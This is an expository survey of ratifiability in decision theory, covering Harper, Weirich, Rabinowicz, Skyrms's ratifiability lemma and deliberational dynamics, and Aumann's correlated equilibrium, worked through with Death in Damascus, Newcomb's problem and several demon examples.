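Harper's rule was to choose whichever ratifiable option has the highest causal expected utility. In Skyrms's version, the agent is 90% confident that the demon predicted the small prize. U is then 0.9 for the small prize and 0.2 for the large one, so the rule selects the small prize, as it does whenever the agent is more than two-thirds confident that it will choose that prize.

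Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objected that these probabilities are out of date as soon as the agent decides. An agent that chooses the large prize thereby learns that the demon predicted that choice. Weirich thought the agent should compare what it would expect from each option supposing it takes that option, and that comparison favors the large prize by 2 to 1. He conceded that Harper's answer might be plausible for an agent whose thinking takes time, but he assumed an agent that thinks instantaneously.

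However, comparing U(A|A) across options is the same as comparing V, and ranking by V allows an option's value as news to count again. In the popcorn case, both options are ratifiable, and the man would go to the lobby on this comparison, by 9 to −0.02, although he is 97% sure that there is no popcorn. Under Harper's rule, he would stay in his seat. In both this case and the one with the large prize, the better outcome looks unlikely only because the agent does not expect to choose the option that goes with it. Anyone who would take the large prize but stay in the cinema seat therefore has to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

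### One ratifiable option, and a bad one

An option can also be the only ratifiable one and still be a poor choice. Suppose that a perfect predictor has set the payoffs as follows:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Do B | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Do C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B looks better than A by 1 if the agent supposes that it will do A, and A looks better than B by 1 if it supposes that it will do B. If it supposes that it will do C, A and B are worth nothing. So C is the only ratifiable option, and an agent strictly required to choose a ratifiable option must take 1, although A and B would each bring 10.

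The first such case was Skyrms's shell game of 1984. The ratifiable shell holds 10 cents if the predictor foresaw that the agent would choose it. Under the same condition, the other two hold $10 and $20. Weirich thought the agent should clearly take the shell with $20. Skyrms credits Rabinowicz with similar examples that involve two ordinary players. In one, if the players know enough about each other's reasoning, each has exactly one ratifiable option, which is never better than either alternative and is sometimes worse.

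The case against C does not depend on how C-takers fare. A defender of C therefore cannot answer it by saying that C-takers are poor because of what the predictor foresaw, which is the reply causal decision theorists give to one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. An agent that gives each option a probability of one-third calculates a causal expected utility of 7 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C. C ranks highest only if the agent is already more than 90% confident that it will do C. For any other agent, a strict requirement of ratifiability overrules causal decision theory's own ranking in favor of an option that is far behind.

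### Harper's remedy

Harper responded by giving the agent more options, called mixed acts, which leave the choice to a chance device with set odds, such as a coin. Harper assumed that the predictor can foresee which mixed act the agent will choose but not the device's outcome.

Suppose that the man in Damascus will travel if a fair coin lands heads. Given that he tosses it, he thinks the book equally likely to list either city. Going to Aleppo, staying and tossing the coin are then each worth 0.5. Neither alternative is worth more than the toss, so the toss is ratifiable. Other odds are not ratifiable. If he used a device with a 70% chance of sending him to Aleppo, and his probability that the book lists Aleppo rose in proportion to 0.66, staying would be worth 0.66 and using the device only about 0.44.

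Tossing the coin also raises his chance of survival from 10% to 50%, because Death predicts people well but cannot predict coin tosses. The toss is therefore a different option from either journey, with its own correlation to the state.

In the example with A, B and C, if the agent supposes that it chooses an even mix of A and B, then the mix, A and B are each worth 10.5 and C is worth 1, so the mix is ratifiable. C remains ratifiable, but Harper's rule now selects the mix unless the agent is already more than 90% sure of C. In Richter's case, being cautious with probability 0.9244 is ratifiable if the agent can expect its partner to choose the same odds. This mixed act is worth 16.8, against 10 for caution alone. It also has the highest V of any mixed act, so a follower of evidential decision theory would choose it. The two theories therefore recommend different acts in Richter's example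 only if the agent cannot randomise.

Harper defended the remedy by comparison with game theory. One can treat Death as an opponent who chooses which city to search for the man. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. There is an equilibrium if the man and Death may randomise, but not if they may only pick cities, since one of them would then always prefer to have chosen differently. Game theorists do not give up on equilibria for this reason, and Harper saw no more reason to give up ratifiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same connection for Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. When each player is good at predicting the other, neither heads nor tails is ratifiable for either player, but flipping the coin is. Skyrms went further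 and linked ratifiability to equilibrium through what players know about their own rationality.

Ratifiability and equilibrium do not match exactly, as Harper's treatment of an asymmetric version of the Damascus case shows. He set the utility of meeting Death at −100 and of escaping at 0, added 5 to both outcomes of staying in Damascus, and held that the man would still end up evenly divided. But if y is the probability that Death looks in Damascus, staying is worth 5 − 100y and going is worth −100 + 100y, which are equal at y = 0.525. If the man's probability for Death's location rises in proportion to the odds he chooses, as in the calculations above, the ratifiable mixed act gives Damascus a probability of 52.5%.

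Harper was right that an even mix guarantees −47.5 wherever Death looks, so the standard theory of two-player games recommends it. But it is ratifiable only if the man thinks that, given that he tosses a fair coin, Death is 52.5% likely to look in Damascus. A game theorist would justify that figure by Death's interests, not by a record of past predictions. The shell game allows the same two calculations. Harper obtained a mix of two-thirds and one-third between the better shells, while Weirich obtained an even mix by assuming that the predictor cares only about being right. Harper noted that the probabilities given a mixed act might not be in proportion if the predictor were a player with preferences.

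Under either method, the ratifiable mixed act only ties with the options it mixes. If the man supposes that he will toss the coin, he expects to do just as well by riding straight to Aleppo. *Comments on McClennen*, a 1991 discussion of such equilibria, calls it strange that the theory insists on one particular mixed act when expected-utility reasoning counts every move in the mix, and every other lottery among those moves, as rational.

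### When randomising is costly, foreseen or impossible

Because of this tie, the remedy fails if randomising carries even a tiny penalty. Suppose that tossing the coin lowers the man's utility by 0.01. Given that he tosses it, his expected utility would be 0.49 from tossing and 0.5 from going straight to Aleppo, so the toss is no longer ratifiable. Neither city is ratifiable either. Yet the toss gives him nearly an even chance of survival. In a much later example, a merchant offers to sell him a coin, and the question is whether he should buy it.

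Weirich stipulated that the agent in his cases cannot randomise, either because the world is deterministic or because randomising is "heavily penalized". He did not describe a predictor who imposes the penalty, but one can be added to the example with A, B and C. Suppose that a predictor who foresees a mixed act sets the payoffs of A and B to 0 and leaves C at 1. Given that the agent mixes A and B, the mix is then worth 0 and C is worth 1, so C is again the only ratifiable option. Rabinowicz also ruled out a coin toss for his two travellers at the fork, supposing that they might be severely punished for trying or that their religion might forbid leaving important choices to chance.

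Skyrms also considered a predictor who can foresee the outcome of the chance device. If Death's book is right 90% of the time about where the coin sends the man, tossing it gives him only a 10% chance of survival. But if he supposes that he will toss the coin, he still thinks the book equally likely to list either city, so going directly to either would be worth 0.5. Neither the toss nor any other option is then ratifiable.

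Harper argued that an agent who merely lacks a coin can still carry out a mixed act. If his reasoning keeps returning him to even odds, he has become a chance device himself, and he would carry out the mixed act if he had to act or acted on a whim. Schwarz similarly argues in *Back to ratificationism?* that if an agent's options are strictly its possible decisions, then states of partial decision should be options too, and being undecided between two acts works like a mixed act. He finds this attractive because it gives advice in the Damascus case and avoids the bad option in cases like the shell game, but he wonders what to say if indecision itself is punished or the agent dislikes leaving things open.

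This reply is weaker than the coin in one respect, because Death predicts people from their character and circumstances and might foresee a whim. In a later post, Schwarz concedes that some problems have no ratifiable act and no stable state of indecision, and says he is not sure what to conclude about them.

### Requirement, part of a procedure, or no reason at all

Harper treated ratifiability as a strict condition on rational choice. He gave it priority over the unrestricted maximisation of U because an agent that commits itself to an unratifiable option immediately has evidence that the commitment is irrational. This argument has some force if the agent could instead commit itself to a ratifiable option without regret. It has much less when every option is unratifiable, since the agent will have grounds for regret whatever it does. It also does little to recommend C, which is attractive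 only because A and B would be worthless to an agent that was going to choose C.

Weirich weakened the test so that it would give acceptable advice without mixed acts. If B looks better than A on the supposition of A, that counts against A only if the agent cannot get back from B to A by a chain of similar steps, in each of which it supposes one option and switches to another that looks at least as good. In the Damascus case, supposing either city makes the other look better, so an agent that switches from Aleppo to Damascus then has a reason to switch back. Weirich held that pursuing such reasons is futile and that both cities pass. From the options that pass, the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that it takes it.

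This procedure selects the large prize from the Nice Demon, either A or B in the three-option example, and caution in Richter's case. If the ride to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 0.1, he should stay in Damascus, by 0.1 to 0. Weirich also proved that if there are finitely many options, at least one passes. Starting from any option, one can move from each option that fails to one that defeats it. This sequence never returns to an earlier option, so it must end at one that passes. In *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1988), Weirich acknowledged that he had left pure causal decision theory to obtain this generality. The second stage evaluates each option together with the earlier circumstances that would have gone with it.

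Rabinowicz (1989), in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, argued that Weirich's rule conflicts with dominance. A case with a perfect predictor shows how that can happen:

| | Predicted X | Predicted Y | Predicted Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do X | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Do Y | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Do Z | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Y pays 1 more than X whatever the predictor foresaw. But if the agent supposes it will choose Y, Z looks better than Y, and if it supposes it will choose Z, X looks better than Z. The objection to X therefore leads back to X, and X passes the test. Each option's value, supposing the agent takes it, is 10 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, so Weirich's rule selects X. With only X and Y available, the problem has the form of Newcomb's problem, with X corresponding to taking one box, and the rule selects Y. Adding Z, which the agent will not choose, reverses the recommendation. Anyone who takes both boxes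 because of dominance should find that unacceptable. Rabinowicz showed that a somewhat stronger test removes the conflict with dominance, but he did not think it made ratifiability a good guide to choice.

Rabinowicz's remaining objection applies to both Harper and Weirich. He held that two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state should be equally worth choosing, yet a requirement of ratifiability can distinguish between them. Suppose that the man could travel to Aleppo by camel or by horse and does not care which. Death foresees 90% of camel journeys, but for some reason the book lists Damascus for 90% of those who go by horse. Going by horse is then ratifiable and going by camel is not. Yet whichever city the book lists, the man's choice of animal makes no difference to whether he survives in Aleppo. Rabinowicz called attending to such differences "wishful acting". A defender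 of ratifiability can reply that 90% of the horse riders survive, but causal decision theorists reject the same argument for taking one box.

Skyrms took the more limited view that an agent that sees it has no ratifiable option may as well forget about ratifiability and take the option with the highest current U, whatever regrets it foresees. He cited Rabinowicz for this policy, although Rabinowicz by then gave ratifiability no weight even when some option was ratifiable. Under either view, a man who is 30% confident that he will go to Aleppo may set out.

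## What an agent who knows it will maximise must expect of itself, 1987 to 1991

Suppose this man also knows that he always takes the option with the highest causal expected utility, and that he has nothing more to learn. Then he cannot remain at 30%, because he can work out that he will go. But once he is certain that he will go, he can work out that he will stay. It is therefore hard to say what he can consistently believe about himself, even before we ask what he ought to do.

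According to a result Skyrms called the ratifiability lemma, an agent that knows it will maximise U, and knows how it will choose, must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable option.

### The lemma and its proof

The agent begins undecided. It has finitely many options, and there are finitely many states, which its choice cannot influence. Before deciding, it will receive one of finitely many pieces of information. Exactly one of these is true, and each has a positive probability at the start. The agent will update by conditioning, so its new probability for each state will be its old probability given what it has learned. It will then choose an option that maximises U, calculated with the new probabilities.

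The agent knows all this in advance, including which option it would choose after each piece of information and how it would break any tie. The lemma is that every option with a positive starting probability is then ratifiable by the agent's starting probabilities. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any option A with a positive probability. At least one piece of information would lead the agent to choose A. Let E be the proposition that some such piece of information is true.
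2. The agent is certain that it will do A if E is true and will not do A otherwise. Learning that it is doing A would therefore change its probabilities for the states exactly as learning E would. So U(B|A) = U(B|E) for every option B.
3. U(B|E) is the average of U(B|e) over the pieces of information e that make up E, weighted by their probabilities given E. Since the agent maximises after each of them, U(A|e) is at least as great as U(B|e) every time.
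4. The averages keep the same order, so U(A|E) ≥ U(B|E). By step 2, U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A), which is the definition of a ratifiable option.

It follows that if an option would fail the test whenever it had a positive probability, the agent must give it probability zero.

A variant of the Damascus case shows the averaging at work. Suppose that a clerk has seen Death's appointment book and will send the man one of three messages. The man has no fixed opinion about Death's accuracy, only these probabilities:

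| Message | Probability of message | Book lists Aleppo, given message | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | He will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly Aleppo" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | stay |
| "Perhaps Aleppo" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | stay |
| "Probably Damascus" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | go |

If he supposes that he will stay, he must have received one of the first two messages, and the probability that the book lists Aleppo is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.78. Damascus is then better by 0.78 to 0.22. If he supposes that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is better by 0.8 to 0.2. Both cities are therefore ratifiable.

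Before any message arrives, U(Aleppo) is 0.51 and U(Damascus) is 0.49, yet the agent gives himself a probability of one half of going to each city. So an agent can know that it will maximise and still give a positive probability to choosing an option that is not best by its present beliefs, as long as it expects to learn something that could make that option best. He also has good reason to wait, because his chance of survival is 0.79 if he acts on the message and 0.51 if he leaves for Aleppo now. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms discusses a theorem that, given Savage's decision theory and updating by conditioning, an informed decision never has lower expected utility than an uninformed one.

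Skyrms allowed that the information might come from "just sitting and thinking", if thinking produces new information. The lemma still applies when the agent expects to learn nothing, but then the agent must already be certain of one particular option, and that option must already be best.

In the clerk's version, Death's book is right about the man only about a fifth of the time. In the original story, it is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, neither city is ratifiable, and the lemma's assumptions cannot all hold. The man therefore cannot believe that Death is this accurate while also knowing for certain that he will maximise and how he will choose. The story gives him good evidence about Death but much less about his own consistency, so it seems more reasonable for him to doubt his consistency.

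### Newcomb's problem with self-knowledge

Taking both boxes is the dominant option, so no information could make taking one box the best. An agent that satisfies the lemma's assumptions must be certain from the start that it will take both.

Evidential decision theory therefore cannot compare the two options. V(one box) depends on the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box. Since taking one box has probability zero, that conditional probability is undefined, and so is V(one box). V(both boxes) is still 51,000 with the 95% predictor. U remains defined for both options and is 1,000 higher for taking both boxes.

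Skyrms called it curious that self-knowledge should remove the conflict between V and U in this way. This result shows that an agent who follows U and knows itself this well never has to ignore a higher V when it takes both boxes. It does not show that two-boxing is right, because the agent follows U by assumption.

The conflict remains in the Nice Demon case if the demon is never wrong and the agent will learn its prediction before choosing. Both prizes are ratifiable and both can have positive probability, so V is well defined. V is twice as high for the large prize as for the small one, while U is higher for the small prize if the agent is confident enough that the demon predicted that choice.

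Skyrms used the same case to argue that V and U do not always agree by the end of deliberation. An agent that is certain the demon is right has to stay certain, because if it raised a probability from zero, it could give away a bet for nothing and later pay to get it back. V therefore stays at 1 for the small prize and 2 for the large one as long as both options remain possible. If the agent settles on the small prize, U ends at 1 for that prize and 0 for the other, even though V was higher for the large prize throughout.

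### The Mean Demon

A second demon punishes the agent for being predictable. It is never wrong, and the agent cannot randomise.

| | Demon predicted option 1 | Demon predicted option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | −100 |

If the agent supposes that it will take option 1, it expects −50 from option 1 and 0 from option 2. If it supposes that it will take option 2, it expects −100 from option 2 and 0 from option 1. Neither option is ratifiable, so the lemma requires the agent to give both probability zero, although it is certain to take one of them.

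The contradiction also appears without the lemma. Whatever the agent learns, it is supposed to know what it will then do. If it knows that it will take option 1, it knows that the demon predicted this, so option 2 is better by 50. If it knows that it will take option 2, option 1 is better by 100. Either way, it is not about to maximise. More information does not help, because an agent that knows its choice also knows the prediction.

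Skyrms then removed one assumption, that the agent knows how it will break ties. Let x be its probability for option 1, and therefore also its probability that the demon predicted option 1. Then

U(option 1) = −50x

U(option 2) = −100(1 − x)

Let x be the agent's probability that it will take option 1. If x is below 2/3, option 1 is strictly better. The agent knows that it will take the better option, so x should be 1, which contradicts the assumption that x is below 2/3. If x is above 2/3, option 2 is strictly better and x should be 0, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is x = 2/3. Both options are then worth about −33.3, so the agent cannot predict which one it will take from knowing that it will maximise.

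This must hold whatever information the agent receives. The agent's starting probability is the average of its possible later ones, so it must also be 2/3, and the agent can learn nothing relevant along the way. Skyrms described the weakened assumptions as "barely consistent", but they are more fragile than that suggests, because an agent that knew it settled ties in favor of option 1 half the time would have to set x at 1/2, where the options are not tied.

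The case also shows why the lemma needs the assumption about ties. At x = 2/3, the options are tied for best given everything the agent has learned. But how the agent breaks the tie is evidence of what the demon predicted, so learning that it is taking option 1 would raise the probability that the demon predicted option 1 from 2/3 to 1. Step 2 of the proof fails because the act provides evidence that the agent did not have when it chose.

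Self-knowledge can also lead to a bad result when a ratifiable option exists. In the earlier example, a perfect predictor made A and B worth 10 to those who chose them, and only C, worth 1, was ratifiable. An agent that satisfies the lemma's assumptions must be certain that it will choose C, and given that certainty, C is its best option. It needs no separate rule favoring ratifiability to choose C. If it does not know how it breaks ties, it may instead assign a probability of one half to choosing A and one half to choosing B, and the two options then tie at 10.5.

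### What a positive probability can mean

If we set aside the view that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts, a positive probability for an inferior option can mean several things, and the lemma applies differently to them.

The agent may be undecided because it has not finished learning or thinking. The option that looks worse now may look best later, as Damascus might for the man awaiting the clerk's message. Under the lemma, an agent who knows that it will maximise can be undecided in this way only between ratifiable options, so it cannot be undecided between one box and two.

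Another possibility is that the agent has reached a decision but thinks it might slip, or might fail to maximise. The lemma excludes this by assuming certainty, and relaxing this assumption slightly undoes the lemma's consequence for Newcomb's problem. If there is a 1% chance that the agent will take one box by mistake, and the predictor foresees mistakes as reliably as decisions, then V(one box) is defined again, at 950,000, while V(two boxes) is 51,000. Skyrms acknowledged that a correlation of this kind can persist when the act probability stays below 1, and gave van Fraassen's prisoner and clone as an example.

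An agent may also maximise without knowing that it does. The man who travels about three mornings in ten, and has never noticed any connection with his calculations, can keep his 30% probability of travelling even if he has chosen the better city every time. The lemma excludes his state of mind too, because it assumes that the agent knows its own rule. Skyrms noted that maximising is compatible with any act probabilities, even in the Mean Demon case. The contradiction there arises only because the agent knows its rule.

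### Correlated equilibrium

The game theorist Aumann had already used the central step of the proof in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He asked what follows if every player maximises expected utility and this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Skyrms pointed out that ratifiability plays a key role in the argument, although Aumann did not isolate the concept and was not in contact with the philosophers working on it.

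The answer was correlated equilibrium, a notion Aumann had introduced in 1974. Imagine that a chance device selects a combination of actions, one for each player, and privately suggests to each player their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from any suggestion, provided that the others follow theirs. Aumann illustrated it with the game of chicken. The row player's payoff comes first:

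| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the device selects each combination except bottom-right with probability 1/3. A row player who receives the suggestion "top" thinks left and right equally likely, and expects 4 from top and 3.5 from bottom. A row player who receives "bottom" knows that the column player was told "left", and would get 7 from bottom and 6 from top. The column player is in the same position. Each player expects 5 on average, more than the 4⅔ each would get in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium.

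The condition is that, for each action j the device might suggest, the expected payoff of j given the suggestion of j is at least as great as that of any alternative q given the same suggestion. Replacing "suggestion" with "choice" gives the definition of a ratifiable option. In the similar account of the contrast with Nash equilibrium in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), a player's beliefs about the others may vary with the player's own strategy, as the row player's do here.

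Aumann's theorem does not use the device. He assumed that each player has some private information, knows their own action, and maximises expected payoff given that information. He also assumed a common prior, so that players with the same information would have the same probabilities. Under these assumptions, the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium. In a proof he called "embarrassingly easy", Aumann observed that an action is best given each piece of information that leads a player to choose it, and then averaged over those pieces of information.

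Players in this model do not have to randomise. In Matching Pennies, each player may know which side they will show, while the other player gives each side a probability of one half. Aumann took the probabilities of a player's actions to describe the uncertainty of an outside observer or another player. In Harper's account of mixed strategies, by contrast, the agent tosses a coin to decide.

Aumann anticipated the worry that players seem to treat their own choices as evidence about other people. He replied that a player is "not really conditioning on his choice, but on the substantive information" behind it. This is true in his model, where a player's information determines the action, so the action cannot provide any further evidence. But in the usual versions of Newcomb's problem and the Damascus case, the predictor relies on facts about the agent's character that the agent may not know,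 so the act can be evidence of something that was not among the agent's reasons.

The Mean Demon's payoffs don't rule out a ratifiable choice in Aumann's setting. Suppose the demon is an ordinary player who gains whatever the agent loses. In the only correlated equilibrium, the agent takes option 1 with probability 2/3, the demon independently predicts option 1 with the same probability, and the prediction is right five times in nine. Whichever option the agent takes, both are worth about −33.3, so both are ratifiable. The demon still wants to match the agent's choice, but it can no longer see the private information the agent acts on.

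The common prior has been the most disputed part of the theorem. If players may start from different probabilities, the result is only a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given that player's own probabilities. Aumann showed that this condition excludes little. In one of his examples, each player's gain is the other's loss, yet both expect to win 3, because each assigns probability two-thirds to winning 9 and one-third to losing 9. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality. This dispute does not affect Skyrms's lemma, which concerns a single agent's probabilities.

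### Comparing an act with one that has probability zero

An agent that is certain it will do A must still be able to judge that A is better than an alternative B, but it cannot condition on B because B has probability zero. *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (Shin, 1991) formalises Jeffrey's idea and derives the same structure more directly from the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it acted otherwise. Shin found that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide under suitable definitions and certain restrictions on beliefs.

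Shin's related chapter, *Counterfactuals and a theory of equilibrium in games* (1992), starts from Jeffrey's framework but departs from its spirit. As Bonanno explains in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each point in Shin's space of possibilities describes a player who is certain of their own action and assigns probabilities to the others' actions. A player who is choosing A judges what would happen if they chose B by looking at the nearest point at which they choose B. Shin stipulated that the player's probabilities for the others' actions are unchanged at that point. Under this stipulation, a player counts as rational exactly when they are rational by Aumann's definition.

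The reconstruction makes explicit an assumption that Aumann left unstated. Bonanno uses a prisoner's dilemma to show that whether cooperating is rational can depend on this assumption. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose a player is certain that both will cooperate. If she holds the other's action fixed when she imagines defecting, she expects 3 instead of 2, so cooperating is irrational. If she believes that the other would defect too, she expects 1, so cooperating is best. Both sets of beliefs are logically coherent.

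Shin's causal verdict therefore comes from his rule for selecting the nearest point, not from self-knowledge alone. U(B|A) contains the same rule, since it is the utility of B calculated with the probabilities that go with A. Bonanno holds that the cooperator's belief may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational, because the choices of two similar people can have a common cause. A causal decision theorist can grant the common cause and still reject the belief, because if the players' similarity has already led the other player to cooperate, the cooperator would not change that choice by defecting now.

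## Deliberation as a repeated calculation, 1982 to 2023

The man in Damascus cannot know from the start both that he will maximise U and which city he will choose. He might still reach a settled opinion by reasoning one step at a time. Skyrms proposed a model of this process in 1982 and developed it in a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

In the model, an undecided agent has a probability for each of its acts. It calculates U for each act and becomes more confident that it will do one of the better ones. It then works out what this new confidence implies about the states and calculates U again.

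### Seeking the good

To separate the better acts from the worse ones, Skyrms compared each act with the average over all of them, weighted by the agent's act probabilities:

U(SQ) = Σ P(A) × U(A)

SQ stands for "status quo". U(SQ) is the utility the agent currently expects from the decision problem, given how likely it thinks it is to choose each option. If the man is 30% confident that he will go to Aleppo, then U(Aleppo) is 0.66, U(Damascus) is 0.34, and U(SQ) is 0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.34, or 0.436.

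Skyrms required that any rule for revising act probabilities "seek the good". Harper (1993) explains in *Dynamic Deliberation* that such a rule raises an act's probability only if the act is worth more than the status quo, and that it raises the total probability of all such acts. These conditions determine the direction of the change but not its size.

Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives Skyrms's reason why the man doesn't simply go to Aleppo after the first calculation. If an agent thinks that its own calculations may produce new information that might change its decision, it would be incoherent to stop. Skyrms added the condition that further thinking must not be too burdensome. Armendt says that a rational choice should take account of everything relevant that the agent believes when it chooses, including what it has just learned about its own inclinations.

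### Death in Damascus, step by step

One of Skyrms's two main rules comes from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. Each act's new probability is

new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(SQ)

Harper calls this the Darwin dynamic. If death is worth 0 and survival is worth 1, a man who starts at p = 0.3 moves to 0.3 × 0.66 / 0.436, or about 0.454. He now thinks it more likely that Death's book lists Aleppo, so he has to recalculate both utilities.

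| Round | Probability of going to Aleppo, p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(SQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.660 | 0.340 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

Aleppo stays ahead throughout, but by a smaller margin each round. Near 0.5, each round removes about four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.5. A man who started at 0.7 would approach 0.5 from the other side.

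The rule uses a ratio, so its result depends on where the utility scale starts. If death were worth 1 and survival 2, the man's preferences would be the same, but the first step would take him only to 0.347. If survival were worth 0 and death −1, the ratio for Aleppo, the better city, would be 0.34/0.564, and the rule would lower its probability. Setting the lowest utility at zero prevents this reversal. The speed of the process still depends partly on a measurement convention, so only its direction and end point can matter much for what the man should do.

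### Overshooting and convergence

Other rules that seek the good never settle. The simplest gives all the probability to whichever act is currently best. If the man starts at 0.3, his probability moves to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and so on forever, with the same reversals as in the informal version of the story.

Skyrms's other main rule is adjustable. It adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let G(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds the status quo, or zero if it does not exceed it. Then

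new P(A) = [k × P(A) + G(A)] / [k + ΣG]

where ΣG adds up G over all the acts and k is a positive constant. A larger k means smaller steps. With k = 1, the man goes from 0.3 to 0.428, 0.463 and 0.480, and approaches 0.5. With k = 0.1, he goes from 0.3 to 0.784, then to 0.172 and 0.845, and ends up swinging between about 0.15 and 0.85.

Skyrms proved that if probabilities change continuously with the calculated utilities, there is at least one deliberational equilibrium, a set of act probabilities that the rule leaves unchanged. Any such equilibrium is also one for every other rule that seeks the good. If some act were worth more than the status quo, the rule would have to raise the total probability of such acts, so the agent would not be at an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, then, no act is worth more than the status quo, and no rule that seeks the good may raise the probability of any act.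 Since the probabilities must add up to 1, none can fall either.

The Darwin rule seeks the good only among acts that the agent thinks it might do, because the rule can never raise a probability from zero. A man who started out certain that he would go to Aleppo would remain certain under this rule, even though Damascus would look better to him by 0.9 to 0.1.

An agent may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, as the man swinging between 0.15 and 0.85 shows. Armendt notes that in the Damascus case the man is certain to converge if he revises his opinion continuously instead of in jumps. To get from one side of 0.5 to the other, p would have to pass through 0.5, where the cities tie and he has no reason to revise it further. If he revises in jumps, he converges only if the jumps shrink quickly enough.

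Skyrms later studied a rule with this property, and Harper describes it. The rule treats each round as a trial and the act that looks best as the observed result. If the man gives his initial opinion the weight of a single observation, his probability moves from 0.3 to 0.65, then to 0.433, 0.575, 0.46 and 0.55. He still overshoots, but the swings shrink toward zero because each new observation is a smaller share of the total.

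The model runs into difficulty if the man can foresee all this. At p = 0.3, his probability that the book lists Aleppo is 0.34, so £0.34 is a fair price to him for a bet that pays £1 if it does. Two rounds later, under the Darwin rule, the fair price is £0.49. If he sold the bet at the start and bought it back at the later price, he would lose £0.15 whatever the book listed. If he knew where his opinion was heading, he could avoid this loss only by adopting the later opinion at once. The model therefore suits an agent that learns the results of its calculations by carrying them out. Skyrms thought that how to represent such learning was "a delicate question", because the new information comes from computation rather than perception.

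### Where deliberation starts

In the Damascus case, every starting point strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same equilibrium under the Darwin rule. If the ride lowers the man's utility by 0.1, the equilibrium moves to 0.4375 but is still the only one. The starting point matters when each act looks better as the agent becomes more confident of doing it. In the variant with a physician who has gone where she expects the man to be, the Darwin rule takes his probability of going from 0.3 to 0.181, 0.067 and 0.013, until he is nearly certain that he will stay. If he starts at 0.7, he becomes nearly certain that he will go. If he starts at exactly 0.5, he remains there, but the slightest inclination toward either act would grow until he was nearly certain of doing it.

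This dependence can help an agent avoid a bad option without a separate rule against it. In an earlier example, a perfect predictor made A and B worth 10 to anyone who chose them, and only C, worth 1, was ratifiable. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, the Darwin rule lowers the probability of C to 0.067 and then to 0.007, and the agent ends up divided evenly between A and B. It moves towards C only if it starts more than about 90% confident that it will choose C.

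Harper gave an example in which an apparently neutral starting point leads to a poor result. One player can take a sure 0.6 or choose between two moves, L and R. A second player, who does not see which of the two moves the first has made, then replies with l or r. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Second player replies l | Second player replies r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.2 |

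Skyrms assumed that players know each other's initial probabilities and rules, so each can reproduce the other's calculations. Suppose each player starts with equal probabilities for all their options. The first player calculates an expected payoff of 0.6 for the sure payment and 0.5 for each of the other moves, L and R. In the first round, the probability of choosing the sure payment rises from 1/3 to 0.375, while the probabilities of L and R each fall to 0.3125. The second player's replies have equal expected payoffs as long as L and R are equally likely, so their probabilities stay equal. The first player settles on the sure payment of 0.6.

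Harper argued that rational players would do better. If the first player were going to play R, the best reply would be r, which would give the first player 0.2 instead of 0.6. The second player, if called on to move, should therefore infer that the first has played L and reply with l. Knowing this, the first player should choose L and get 1. Harper concluded that the dynamics needs an account of which starting probabilities are reasonable. The same gap exists for an agent deciding alone, as in the physician case, where the man's initial opinion of himself determines where his deliberation ends and the rule does not assess whether that opinion is reasonable.

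Harper also noticed that the Darwin rule keeps an agent deliberating when there is nothing left to learn. In another of his games, the second player's move is settled after one round, but the first player's probability for the better act rises only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889. Skyrms justified further rounds by saying they might bring new information, so once they cannot, the agent might as well act.

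### What an equilibrium recommends

If an equilibrium puts all the probability on one act, that act is ratifiable, because no alternative looks better to an agent that is certain it will do it. An equilibrium can also exist when no option is ratifiable. In the Damascus case, the man's opinion is stable at p = 0.5, although neither city is ratifiable.

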